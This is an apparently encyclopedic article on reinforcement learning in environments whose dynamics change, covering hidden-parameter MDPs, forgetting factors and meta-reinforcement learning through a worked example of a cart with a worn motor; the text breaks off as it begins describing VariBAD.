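# Reinforcement learning when the dynamics change: hidden-parameter MDPs, meta-reinforcement learning and drift detection in world models

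## What it means for an environment's dynamics to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn high scores. Engineers have trained robots to walk by rewarding forward motion. The standard methods assume that an action taken in a given situation always has the same effects, or the same odds of each effect. In practice, these can change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists user behaviour, network traffic and weather among the things that may change while an agent is at work. A robot's parts also wear out, which changes how it responds to the same action.

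### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a; it then receives a reward and finds itself in a next state s'. The dynamics are the rule p(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state after an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

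G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

Many problems also break naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. When one episode ends, the next begins from a standard starting point.

In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The chapter also counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and linkages. Wear in a robot's motor is therefore a change in the environment.

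### A motor that loses half its strength

Take a cart on a straight track. Its position x changes at each step according to

x' = x + g·a + noise

where the action a is either +1 (push forward) or −1 (push back), and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The number g is the motor gain, the distance that one push moves the cart on average. A healthy motor has g = 1.0. At some point the motor wears and g falls to 0.5. In the notation above, p(x'|x,a) is a bell curve centred on x + g·a, and the wear moves its centre while leaving its width alone.

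Control engineers have studied closely related systems for decades. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computes a control law for a gain that is constant but unknown. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) applies an early method related to today's reinforcement learning to a gain that varies over time. More recently, *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) halves the actuator gain of a simulated walking robot to represent motor wear.

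Now suppose the cart starts at 0, and the reward depends on how close it is to position 4 when a ten-step episode ends. The state must then include the number of steps left, or it would not be Markov. With the healthy motor, seven pushes forward and three back leave the cart at 4 on average. With the worn motor, the same pushes leave it at 2 on average, and it takes nine pushes forward and one back to reach 4.

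Not every change in the dynamics requires new behaviour. A policy that watches the cart's position and pushes forward whenever the cart is short of the target works for any positive gain, though the cart now needs about eight pushes to get there instead of four. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar point about cartpole, a benchmark in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Changing the pole's mass or length does not change the best policy, since a pole falling to the left still calls for a push to the left. The change does harm when the policy has the old gain built into it, for example in its timing. An agent that waits until four steps before the deadline, because four pushes used to be enough, ends up at 2 with no time left to correct.

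The change is also hard to detect from a single step. A forward push moves the cart 1.0 on average before the wear and 0.5 after it, a difference of one standard deviation of the noise. A movement of 0.75 is equally likely under either gain.

### A rule that depends on time, or a variable out of sight

Lee and Shim (2025) point out in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* that if the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state, the state left out some information, and strictly speaking the problem was never an MDP in that state alone. In the cart example, x and the step count seemed to be a complete description only because g was constant.

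*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) presents two ways to repair the description. The first lets the rule depend on time, p(s'|s,a,t), so that g becomes a function g(t). The second assumes that the world follows one fixed law and that the agent sees only part of the world. The full state of the cart is then the pair (x, g), plus the step count, and the fixed law also covers how g changes.

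A problem whose dynamics change over time can also be described as one with fixed dynamics and a partly hidden state. If the dynamics depend on the time t, adding t to the state s gives a larger state ŝ = (s, t) whose dynamics are fixed, though the agent observes only s. Khetarpal and colleagues also state the converse, that any problem with a partly hidden state can be recast as an MDP that changes over time.

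The second description has a name, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and a rule O(o|s',a) that gives the probability of each observation o once action a has led to state s'. Since the agent cannot read off the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the update from an old belief b to a new one b':

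b'(s') = O(o|s',a) · Σ_s p(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b)

The sum uses the dynamics to turn the old belief into a prediction of the next state. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their example is a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start, the robot assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief over cells 1 to 4 becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, and the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736. The robot has learned a good deal about its location from not seeing the goal. Once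 an agent has a belief computed this way, no further detail about its past actions and observations would improve its choices.

The same arithmetic applies when the unknown is the motor gain g instead of the robot's location. The agent never observes g, but each push gives evidence about it.

Which description is better depends on how regular the change is. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats an environment that jumps between hidden modes with fixed probabilities. The larger system is useful here because its long-run behaviour is well defined and an agent can learn about it. When the change is arbitrary, the equivalence still holds but is of little use, because each value of t occurs only once, and Khetarpal and colleagues concede that the resulting POMDP may depend on an unlimited history.

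### Four questions about a change

Any environment that changes is usually called "non-stationary", a label too broad to be useful alone. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang et al., 2025), a simulation toolkit for such environments, classifies them by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it can know the new value. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) uses a similar scheme, with more emphasis on how the change unfolds over time. Four questions cover most of the differences between cases.

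For the cart, only the dynamics change. In other problems, the reward, the sensors or the meaning of an action changes. The agent can find these changes hard to tell apart. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes how an agent may meet apparent change because its perception is imperfect, even though the physics stays the same. A faulty sensor that registered half of every movement would look very much like a motor at half strength. It also matters whether the change depends on the agent's actions, as when a motor wears faster under hard driving, or is independent of them, like the weather.

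Dynamics can change between episodes or within one, and Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) test both cases in *Adaptive World Models*. In the easier case, the dynamics vary between episodes but stay fixed within each, so an agent that knows this can discard old evidence at the start of every episode. When the dynamics change within an episode, the agent's memory mixes evidence from before and after the change. If a motor's gain drops from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the last ten pushes, the average movement per push is about 0.75, which matches neither the old gain nor the new one.

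A change in dynamics can be abrupt or gradual, and it can be recurring or one-way. Abrupt changes divide time into regimes, stretches during which the dynamics stay the same, with a changepoint between each regime and the next. Gradual drift has no changepoint because the dynamics move in small steps that add up. A common way to make "gradual" precise is to require that the dynamics at times t and t' differ by less than C·|t − t'| for some constant C. In a recurring change, the old conditions return, as when a robot picks up a crate and later puts it down. A worn motor, by contrast, stays worn until someone repairs it. Change can also be both gradual and recurring. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies a hidden parameter that follows a random process such as a noisy sine wave, so that similar values keep coming back. Some assumption about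 how the dynamics change is unavoidable because, as Khetarpal and colleagues observe, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from.

Models of changing environments differ in what the agent is told about a change. The toolkit of Keplinger and colleagues can send the agent a flag that something has changed, the flag with the size of the change, or an up-to-date model for planning. They also tabulate eleven earlier models of changing environments. Six assume that the agent is notified of a change, and only two assume that it also learns the new value. Without notice, the agent has to rely on its own data, which may not reveal the change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes changes that leave the system's behaviour under the current policy exactly as it was. For example, if a cart's motor weakens only in reverse, a policy that always pushes forward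 produces the same data as before, and the agent can detect the change only by pushing backwards.

In these terms the worn motor is an abrupt, one-way change in the dynamics, and nobody announces it.

### Three approaches

The hidden-parameter approach assumes that a few unobserved numbers determine the dynamics, and the agent infers them from recent transitions. The cart has one such number, g, so the agent maintains a belief over g and uses it to choose its pushes.

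Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks, each with its own dynamics, so that it learns how to adapt as well as how to act. An agent trained on gains from 0.3 to 1.2 would already have practised with gains like the worn motor's, and should adjust its timing after a few weak pushes.

The remaining approach uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the next states and rewards. The agent, such as one of the Dreamer family, trains its policy on those predictions. When the gain halves, the model's prediction errors rise sharply, which triggers relearning.

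The approaches differ in how they assume regimes follow one another. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assume that the hidden parameter stays fixed throughout a task and that the agent knows when a new task begins. Meta-training typically draws its tasks from a fixed distribution. Yang assumes that the dynamics change abruptly once, at an unknown time, and then stay the same.

They differ, too, on whether the agent needs an explicit estimate of g at all, or whether a network's memory can do the same job without ever singling it out. Then there is the change that nobody prepared for. If a repair crew crosses the wires and the gain becomes −0.5, a belief that covers only positive gains has no room for the truth, and training on positive gains offers no practice at it. Relearning from fresh data has no such built-in limit, but it takes time, and the cart performs badly meanwhile. (Theorists measure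 this kind of loss as dynamic regret, the reward forgone relative to an agent that always uses the best policy of the moment.)

Finally, the agent has to decide what to keep after a change. Yang's agent discards most of its old experience but keeps its policy and the part of the network that encodes observations. This makes sense if a worn motor stays worn, but if a mechanic replaces the motor the next morning, the discarded experience would be useful again.

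## Inferring a few hidden parameters: the hidden-parameter MDP

The hidden-parameter approach assumes that objects or machines of the same kind differ in only a few parameters. Two baseball bats, for example, may differ in length and mass, and those two numbers are enough to predict how each bat will swing. A robot that has swung many bats has already learned how length and mass affect a swing, so it only has to find their values for a new bat. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, who use this example, think the same is true of driving different cars and handling cups with different amounts of liquid.

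If the claim is true, an agent can learn from much less data. Suppose an agent divides the cart's track into 20 positions and learns the effect of each of its two actions at each position separately. It then has 40 averages to estimate. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 50 pushes give one average with a standard error of about 0.07 (0.5/√50), and all 40 averages take 2,000 pushes. An agent that knows the same gain g applies everywhere can pool its data and reach the same precision with 50 pushes in total. The reduction is larger in larger state spaces, since there is still only one number to estimate.

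A real robot has far more than one physical parameter that could change. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 119 in a simulated humanoid. It used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter would alter the probability of the movements the robot observes, to select the parameters that could be estimated from the robot's data. The 16 selected parameters accounted for 53.1% of the error in predicting the humanoid's motion. The selected group accounted for 65.9% of the error for a four-legged robot with 54 parameters, and 47.2% for a robotic hand with 104. The error is markedly concentrated in the selected parameters, but about half of the humanoid's error remains unexplained, so "a few numbers" is at best an approximation for such a complex robot.

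The claim looks stronger if the agent does not have to recover the true physical values. If a motor's force and a cart's mass both double, the cart accelerates exactly as before, so the agent cannot determine the two values separately by pushing the cart. It doesn't need to, because their ratio is enough to predict the motion. Yu and colleagues found similarly that, in their robots, exploration aimed at the identifiable parameters cut prediction error by 35% compared with exploration aimed at all of them, although the parameter estimates were about equally inaccurate. An agent can predict well with a short description of the dynamics that does not correspond to physical parameters such as mass and friction.

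### The definition and its two assumptions

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris gave this idea a formal shape, the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, or HiP-MDP. It is a tuple

(S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ)

in which S and A are the sets of states and actions, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of values that the hidden parameters can take. P_Θ is the prior, which gives the probability of each value before the agent has seen anything of a new task. The dynamics T(s'|s,a,θ) depend on the hidden parameters θ as well as on the state and action. Any single choice of θ yields an ordinary MDP, so the tuple describes a whole family of them. For the cart, θ is the gain g.

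Because the agent cannot observe θ, a HiP-MDP is a kind of POMDP. It is much easier to solve than most POMDPs because it makes two strong assumptions. θ stays the same throughout each task, and the agent knows when a new task begins.

The first assumption simplifies the belief update. In the corridor example, the robot had to predict where its move had taken it before it could use what it saw. A parameter that never moves needs no such prediction, so the agent just reweights its old belief by how well each value explains the latest transition:

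b'(θ) ∝ T(s'|s,a,θ) · b(θ)

Under the second assumption, the agent knows when to discard this belief and start again from the prior. The worn motor violates both assumptions, because its gain changes during a task and nobody tells the agent.

*Ada-Diffuser* (2026) still defines a HiP-MDP as a family of MDPs whose context is hidden and fixed for each episode. Some authors loosen this definition. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, allows the hidden parameter to change during an episode.

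### Learning the family from data

The definition does not say how the agent comes to know T, the effect of the hidden parameters on the dynamics. An engineer can sometimes derive it from physics, but Doshi-Velez and Konidaris thought the simplifications this requires would usually make the result brittle. They proposed to learn it from a batch of earlier tasks instead. In their model, the change in the d-th coordinate of the state, when the agent takes action a in task b, is

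s'_d − s_d = Σ_k z_kad · w_kb · f_kad(s) + noise

Each f is a basis function, a pattern of change that all the tasks share. Each w is a weight that sets how strongly the pattern shows up in task b, and these weights are the hidden parameters. Each z is a switch, either 0 or 1, that determines whether pattern k matters for this coordinate and action. The first pattern has its weight fixed at 1, so it captures the average behaviour of the family and the others describe departures from it.

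The model treats each basis function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, so the function needs no preset formula. Given the function's values at some points, the Gaussian process predicts its values everywhere else, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The prior on the switches is the Indian buffet process, which allows an unlimited number of factors but makes it likely that a few are used much more often than the rest. The designer therefore does not have to set the number of hidden parameters in advance.

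All of this learning happens before the agent meets the new task. Once the functions and switches are in place, the agent has only the weights left to find, and its belief about them is a normal distribution that it can update in one step. Let P be the inverse of the belief's covariance (for a single weight, one divided by the variance) and let h be P times the mean. After a transition in which the state changes by Δ, the update is

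P ← P + FᵀΣ⁻¹F

h ← h + FᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

where F holds the values of the basis functions at the current state and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The new mean is P⁻¹h. The arithmetic is cheap, and the agent never has to store old transitions, because P and h already summarise them.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris first tested the model on cartpole, varying the mass and length of the pole. They trained it on data from seven settings (the paper's list prints one of them twice). Then they took 25 combinations of mass and length, most of them new to the model, gave it 50 transitions from each, and measured its predictions on 50 others. For comparison, they fitted a single Gaussian process to the old data alone, to the 50 new points alone, and to both together. The mean squared errors were:

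| Change to predict | Old data only | 50 new points only | Old and new pooled | Hidden-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cart velocity | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pole angle | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Pole angular velocity | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

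The hidden-parameter model cut the error for the cart's velocity to less than a third of the pooled model's, and for the pole's angular velocity to a sixth. It barely improved the predictions of position and angle, as expected, because the changes in these over one time step depend only on the current velocities, not on the pole's mass or length. Pooling the 50 new points with the old data did no better than using the old data alone, because 50 points have little effect in a large dataset when the model's inputs don't indicate that they come from a different pole.

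The model ended up with four factors in every run, although only two physical quantities, mass and length, varied. One factor represented the average behaviour, one rose with both mass and length, another rose with mass alone, and the last looked like a correction for extreme lengths. A weighted sum needs extra terms to represent effects that do not simply add together.

Better predictions do not always lead to better control, and in cartpole the best policy is the same for every pole. In acrobot, the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright by applying torque at the joint between the links. This is a harder test because a policy learned for one pair of link masses usually does badly on another. Over 16 pairs of masses, the hidden-parameter agent came close to the best achievable performance by its second episode and reached near-optimal performance by its fifth. An agent that started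 from one average model of all the training data took 15 episodes to reach near-optimal performance.

### Hidden parameters as inputs to a neural network

The 2013 model had an awkward requirement. To compare tasks, it needed to know what each action did in the same set of states in every one of them. Robots can sometimes drive to identical positions, but doctors cannot put two patients through identical histories. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, removed this requirement by changing where the hidden parameters enter. They fed w into a neural network along with the state and the action:

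s' ≈ T(s, a, w) + noise

The hidden parameters can now interact with the state in any way the network can represent, and the network predicts all the coordinates together instead of one at a time. Because it is a Bayesian neural network, with a probability distribution over its connection strengths instead of single values, its predictions come with estimates of their uncertainty. It was also faster to train. On a small navigation problem, 300 episodes took just over 8 hours with the network and nearly 70 with Gaussian processes.

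In a new task, the agent draws w at random from the prior and acts for one exploratory episode. It first adjusts w to fit what it saw while holding the network fixed, then alternates small adjustments to w and to the network. Killian and colleagues found that if either changed too fast, the network learned to ignore one of its inputs. Finally, the agent trains a new policy on simulated episodes from the adjusted model, starting with a batch of 500.

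In the navigation problem, a hidden switch decides which way the actions move the agent, where a wall stands and which way the wind blows. After the exploratory episode, the new model produced a better policy than its four rivals: a weighted-sum version of the model, a single average model, a model trained from scratch, and a model-free agent, which made no progress in its first ten episodes. Killian and colleagues attribute the advantage over the weighted sum to nonlinear interactions between the hidden parameter and the state. That explanation is not quite convincing here, because with only two kinds of task, a sum of two basis functions, one for each kind, can represent the dynamics exactly. The weighted-sum version probably did worse because it had trouble learning them.

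On acrobot, with four hidden parameters (the masses and lengths of the links), the new model needed one episode to learn an optimal policy, and the other model-based methods needed two. The most ambitious test was a simulated patient with HIV. The agent observed six blood markers and every five days chose either of two drugs, both or neither. Twenty-two hidden parameters governed the patient's physiology, but the agent described each patient with five numbers and after one episode had found a better treatment policy than the other methods had. The training data came from five patients, and five numbers can easily distinguish five patients however many parameters differ between them. The evidence for low dimensionality is therefore the model's success on a patient outside the training data.

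An episode in this simulator lasts 1,000 days. The agent learned to treat the patient well on its second attempt, but a real patient could not restart treatment from the beginning. In *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019) reran the three problems with a single episode in which the agent had to both learn and perform. Killian's method, which could retrain every ten steps, failed to adapt on the HIV problem, though it needed so much computation that this test was limited to three runs. In the navigation problem, it took many more steps than Yang and colleagues' own method and about 10,000 times as much computation.

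Their alternative uses neither a model of the dynamics nor retraining. A special probing policy acts for the first few steps of the episode, and a network estimates the hidden parameters from what happens. A single policy, trained in advance for all values of the parameters, then takes the estimate as an input and acts immediately. This method performed best on the HIV problem. Surprisingly, a policy given the patient's true parameters did no better there than one that ignored them, perhaps because it was trained on too few examples to learn how to use so many parameters. Identifying the hidden parameters is useful only if the right behaviour depends on them, and on acrobot a policy trained on the hardest cases, without any inference, beat every other method by a small margin.

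### Hidden goals, and planning with a belief

The 2013 HiP-MDP keeps the reward the same across tasks. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets hidden parameters determine the reward too, so a robot arm might have to infer both the weight of its load and where to deliver it. Perez and colleagues tried one model with a single set of hidden variables for both dynamics and reward, and another with a separate set for each. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) builds on this generalised version of the HiP-MDP.

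Their agent plans afresh at every step instead of training a policy. It proposes 512 sequences of actions and simulates each several times, drawing the hidden variables anew from its current belief each time. It keeps the 10% with the highest average reward, proposes new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. Then it carries out only the first action of the best plan. Because the simulations draw from the belief, a plan that works only with a light load scores badly while the belief still includes heavy loads. Unlike the probing policy of Yang and colleagues, this procedure does not choose actions in order to gain information.

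Perez and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated four-legged robot that had to discover which of its legs had stopped responding and in which direction it should walk. They trained it on 12 of 28 combinations. On combinations it had not seen, it performed well in the first episode and beat PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning method that had up to about 15 times as much training data. The version of the agent with separate variables for dynamics and reward did as well as the other version on these combinations, and better when the robot had to walk in a direction not used in training.

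A smaller experiment more closely resembles the worn-motor example. Perez and colleagues gave an agent the equations of motion for a version of cartpole and had it infer the strength of its pushes, the length of the pole and the position of the goal. In the fourth episode they suddenly moved the goal. The agent's estimate of the goal position changed while its other two estimates stayed the same, so it did not have to relearn them. Because the experiment covered only two tasks and used a known model, it is more an illustration than a test.

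### Back to weighted sums

Some recent work has returned to the weighted sum of 2013, with neural networks instead of Gaussian processes as the basis functions. This model is called a function encoder, and the agent describes new dynamics by the coefficients of the sum. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments*, trained such functions on a simulated off-road vehicle's trips over various terrains. On a new terrain, the vehicle collects a little data, finds the coefficients by least squares and plans with the resulting model. It hit fewer obstacles than a vehicle whose learned model stayed fixed.

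*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) gives the coefficients to the policy as an extra input and to a safety filter, which uses them to predict the result of each candidate action and block those that come too close to an obstacle. The simulated robots differed in gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia from episode to episode, and the agent had to infer the differences. It balanced reward and safety better than six established methods, even though those methods received the true values. However, the agent also enforced safety differently from those methods, so the comparison does not show how much the inference itself helped.

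In the same experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained the basis functions on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, a million transitions in total, before they began training the policy. A hidden-parameter agent identifies a new task quickly because it, or someone else, has already done the training needed to learn the family of tasks.

### The worn motor

The original assumptions have held for almost every agent so far. The cart example shows what happens when they fail. Suppose the agent starts with a normal prior for the gain, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.25. For the cart, F in the online update above is the action a, and Σ is the noise variance, 0.5² = 0.25. The prior gives P = 1/0.25² = 16 and h = 16 × 0.75 = 12. Each push, forward or back, adds 1/0.25 = 4 to P. It also adds to h four times the distance the cart moved in the direction of the push. The prior therefore has as much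 weight as four pushes.

After 100 pushes with a healthy motor, P is 416 and h averages 12 + 400 = 412. The agent's estimate of the gain therefore averages 412/416 = 0.990, with a standard deviation of 1/√416 = 0.049.

Now the gain falls to 0.5, but the agent is not told. After another 100 pushes, P is 816 and h is 412 + 200 = 612, so the estimate is back at its initial value of 0.75. Its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.035, which puts the true gain about seven standard deviations away. The agent is nearly certain of a value that is 50% too high. If it waited as long as its estimate allowed before heading for position 4, it would leave time for six pushes when it needs eight, and would finish at position 3.

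The agent recovers very slowly. After n pushes with the worn motor, its estimate is (412 + 2n)/(416 + 4n), which comes within 0.05 of the truth only when n reaches about 916. Recovery takes even longer if the motor ran well for longer. After 1,000 healthy pushes instead of 100, the agent would need about 9,000 pushes with the worn motor. This happens because the update for P depends on the actions and the noise level but not on the cart's movement, so the agent only becomes more certain, however surprising the movements are. That is correct for a parameter that cannot change, because any surprise must then be noise.

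If the agent is told of the change and returns to its prior, it recovers much faster. Its estimate after n pushes, averaged over many runs, is then (12 + 2n)/(16 + 4n), which comes within 0.05 of the new true value after 16 pushes. Any one estimate may be further off, because the belief still has a standard deviation of 0.11 at that point. Without the announcement the agent needs 916 pushes, so the second assumption of the HiP-MDP saves 900 pushes in this example.

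If the agent isn't told when the dynamics change, it can instead gradually reduce the weight of old observations. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) do this in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, the agent multiplies both P and h by the factor before it adds each new observation. With a factor of 0.9, a push counts for 90% of its original weight after one step and about 35% after ten. P then settles at 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, equivalent to ten pushes at full weight, instead of growing without limit.

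The cart's agent now recovers quickly. Its estimate covers half the distance from 1.0 to 0.5 in 7 pushes, since 0.9⁷ is just under a half, and comes within 0.05 of the true gain, on average, in 22. But with so little evidence in memory, noise keeps the estimate moving around the true gain with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.115, however long the motor stays the same. At a true gain of 0.5, errors of up to that size put the estimated length of the trip to position 4 anywhere from six and a half to more than ten pushes. The belief's own standard deviation is larger, 1/√40 = 0.158, because the update treats old measurements as if they had been noisier than they were. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the actual scatter to 0.035, but the estimate would then take 69 pushes to get halfway.

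For a fast vehicle on changing ground, quick recovery may be worth the loss of precision. Ward and colleagues combined the forgetting factor with a function encoder, so that the vehicle revises its coefficients after every measurement instead of once per terrain. In a simple simulated oscillator, the model became accurate again within about five seconds of a change in the hidden parameter. MAML, a meta-learning method that adapts by adjusting a whole network, made no meaningful progress in the same test. The researchers also drove a small wheeled robot on an ice rink. They report fewer collisions across their simulated and real driving tests than with a fixed model or meta-learning.

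Another problem with a constant forgetting factor is that it discards old evidence even when new data are uninformative. If the cart could also stand still, each idle step would remove a tenth of the agent's remaining evidence about the motor's gain and add none. After 22 such steps, nine-tenths of that evidence would be gone, even though the motor had not changed.

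## Learning to adapt from many tasks: meta-reinforcement learning

The best forgetting factor depends on how fast the dynamics change, so an engineer who doesn't know the rate of drift has to guess. Suppose the cart's gain changes by a random amount with each push, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise in each movement has a standard deviation of 0.5. When the drift is small compared with the noise, as it is here, the best estimate of the gain gives each new push a weight of about 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which corresponds to a forgetting factor of 0.9. If the changes in gain are ten times smaller, the best weight is about 0.01 and the best factor is 0.99.

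In meta-reinforcement learning, training produces the adaptation rule. The designer supplies many simulated tasks, such as carts whose gains differ between tasks or drift over time, and reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network until it earns high returns across all of them. A network that gives too much or too little weight to evidence from new pushes earns lower returns, so training moves it towards the right weighting.

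### The case for a learned rule

The best argument for this approach is that the ideal rule is often too hard to derive, while examples of the problem are easy to generate. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, made the argument precise for prediction. Training repeatedly draws a task from some distribution, generates a sequence x from it and adjusts the network to make that sequence more probable. Let ξ(x) be the probability of the sequence averaged over all the tasks. The expected extra loss of any other predictor ρ is

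E[log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)] = KL(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. The best predictor is therefore ξ itself, which is what an agent would get by starting from the correct prior over tasks and updating it by Bayes' rule. The designer never has to write down the prior or the update. The argument assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it.

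To test whether real networks meet these conditions, Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on streams of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant for a while, then jumped without notice. For two patterns of jumps, exact Bayesian algorithms already existed, which average over a vast number of ways to divide the stream into regimes. In their best training runs, all the networks predicted nearly as well as these algorithms, though a plain recurrent network fell slightly short on one pattern. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and predicted as well as an algorithm that was given the location of every jump, which would be impossible with a constant forgetting factor.

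*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) lists three further difficulties for an agent that has to act. The designer usually doesn't know which parameters describe the family of tasks, often can't compute the exact belief over them, and typically couldn't plan with that belief even if it could be computed. Meta-training can avoid all three, but the designer must have a suitable family of tasks to train on.

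### What the agent maximises

Each task M has its own dynamics and rewards, and the agent meets tasks drawn from a distribution p(M). In each task it acts for N episodes of H steps, or H⁺ = N × H steps in total. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{M∼p(M)} [ Σ_t γᵗ r_{t+1} ], with t running from 0 to H⁺ − 1

The sum starts at the agent's first step in the new task, so it includes the return the agent earns before it knows what the task is. If an agent experimented for three episodes and performed perfectly in the fourth, the reward it missed in the first three would still lower the sum.

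Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe meta-reinforcement learning as training at two levels. At the inner level, the agent adapts to one task with little data. At the outer level, training improves what all the tasks share, so that later inner-level adaptation works better. The designer holds some tasks out of training to test how well the agent adapts.

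### Exploration as part of the best policy

Because early return counts, the agent has to decide how much effort to put into identifying its task. Suppose the cart has two motors and uses one per trip. The main motor reliably earns 6 points. The spare is equally likely to be healthy and earn 10 or worn and earn nothing, and one trip shows which. With one trip left, the agent should use the main motor, since the spare earns only 5 on average. With two trips left, it should try the spare first. That trip earns 5 on average, and the agent can then use the better motor on the second, for an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The total is 13, compared with 12 for using the main motor twice.

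The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process turns this reasoning into a general definition. It is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s, b), where s is the observed state and b is the agent's belief about the dynamics and rewards. After an action, the new state s' follows the dynamics averaged over the belief, and the belief moves to the one that Bayes' rule gives:

p(s', b' | s, b, a) = E_b[p(s'|s,a)] · 1[b' = b updated on the new transition]

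The last factor is 1 if b' is the correct updated belief and 0 otherwise. The reward is also an average over the belief. A policy that maximises return in this larger MDP is called Bayes-optimal. It needs no curiosity bonus, because exploration that improves later decisions already raises the expected return. The 2019 paper *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* showed that here, as in other POMDPs, the best policy needs only the current state and the belief.

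Zintgraf and colleagues illustrated the difference this makes with an agent that must find a hidden goal in a grid, in episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent that uses posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one possible goal at random from its belief, walks straight there and then picks another. It crosses the same cells repeatedly and needs six episodes to do as well.

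Exact planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP is feasible only for very small problems. Zintgraf and colleagues also point out that the belief concerns dynamics and rewards that stay constant throughout a task, whereas the hidden state in a general POMDP may change at any time. This restriction matters if a motor wears during the task.

### RL²: adaptation in a network's memory

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the simplest of the three main methods. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training goes as follows:

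1. Draw a task and clear the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, the previous action and reward, and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended. The network updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
3. When an episode ends, put the agent back at the start but keep the hidden state.
4. After several episodes, adjust the network's weights by ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the total reward over all of them.

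After training, the weights stay fixed. Weak first pushes of the cart leave the network in a different hidden state from strong ones, so it can choose a different action at the same position, even though it was never explicitly trained to estimate a gain.

However, step 1 assumes that something outside the network decides what counts as a change of environment. In the version that Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) tested in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, the hidden state persists while the agent interacts with one environment and resets when the environment changes.

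### VariBAD: a learned belief

VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, also uses a recurrent network, but trains it to produce an explicit belief. A short vector m stands for the task, much as the hidden parameters do in a HiP-MDP. The method has three parts:

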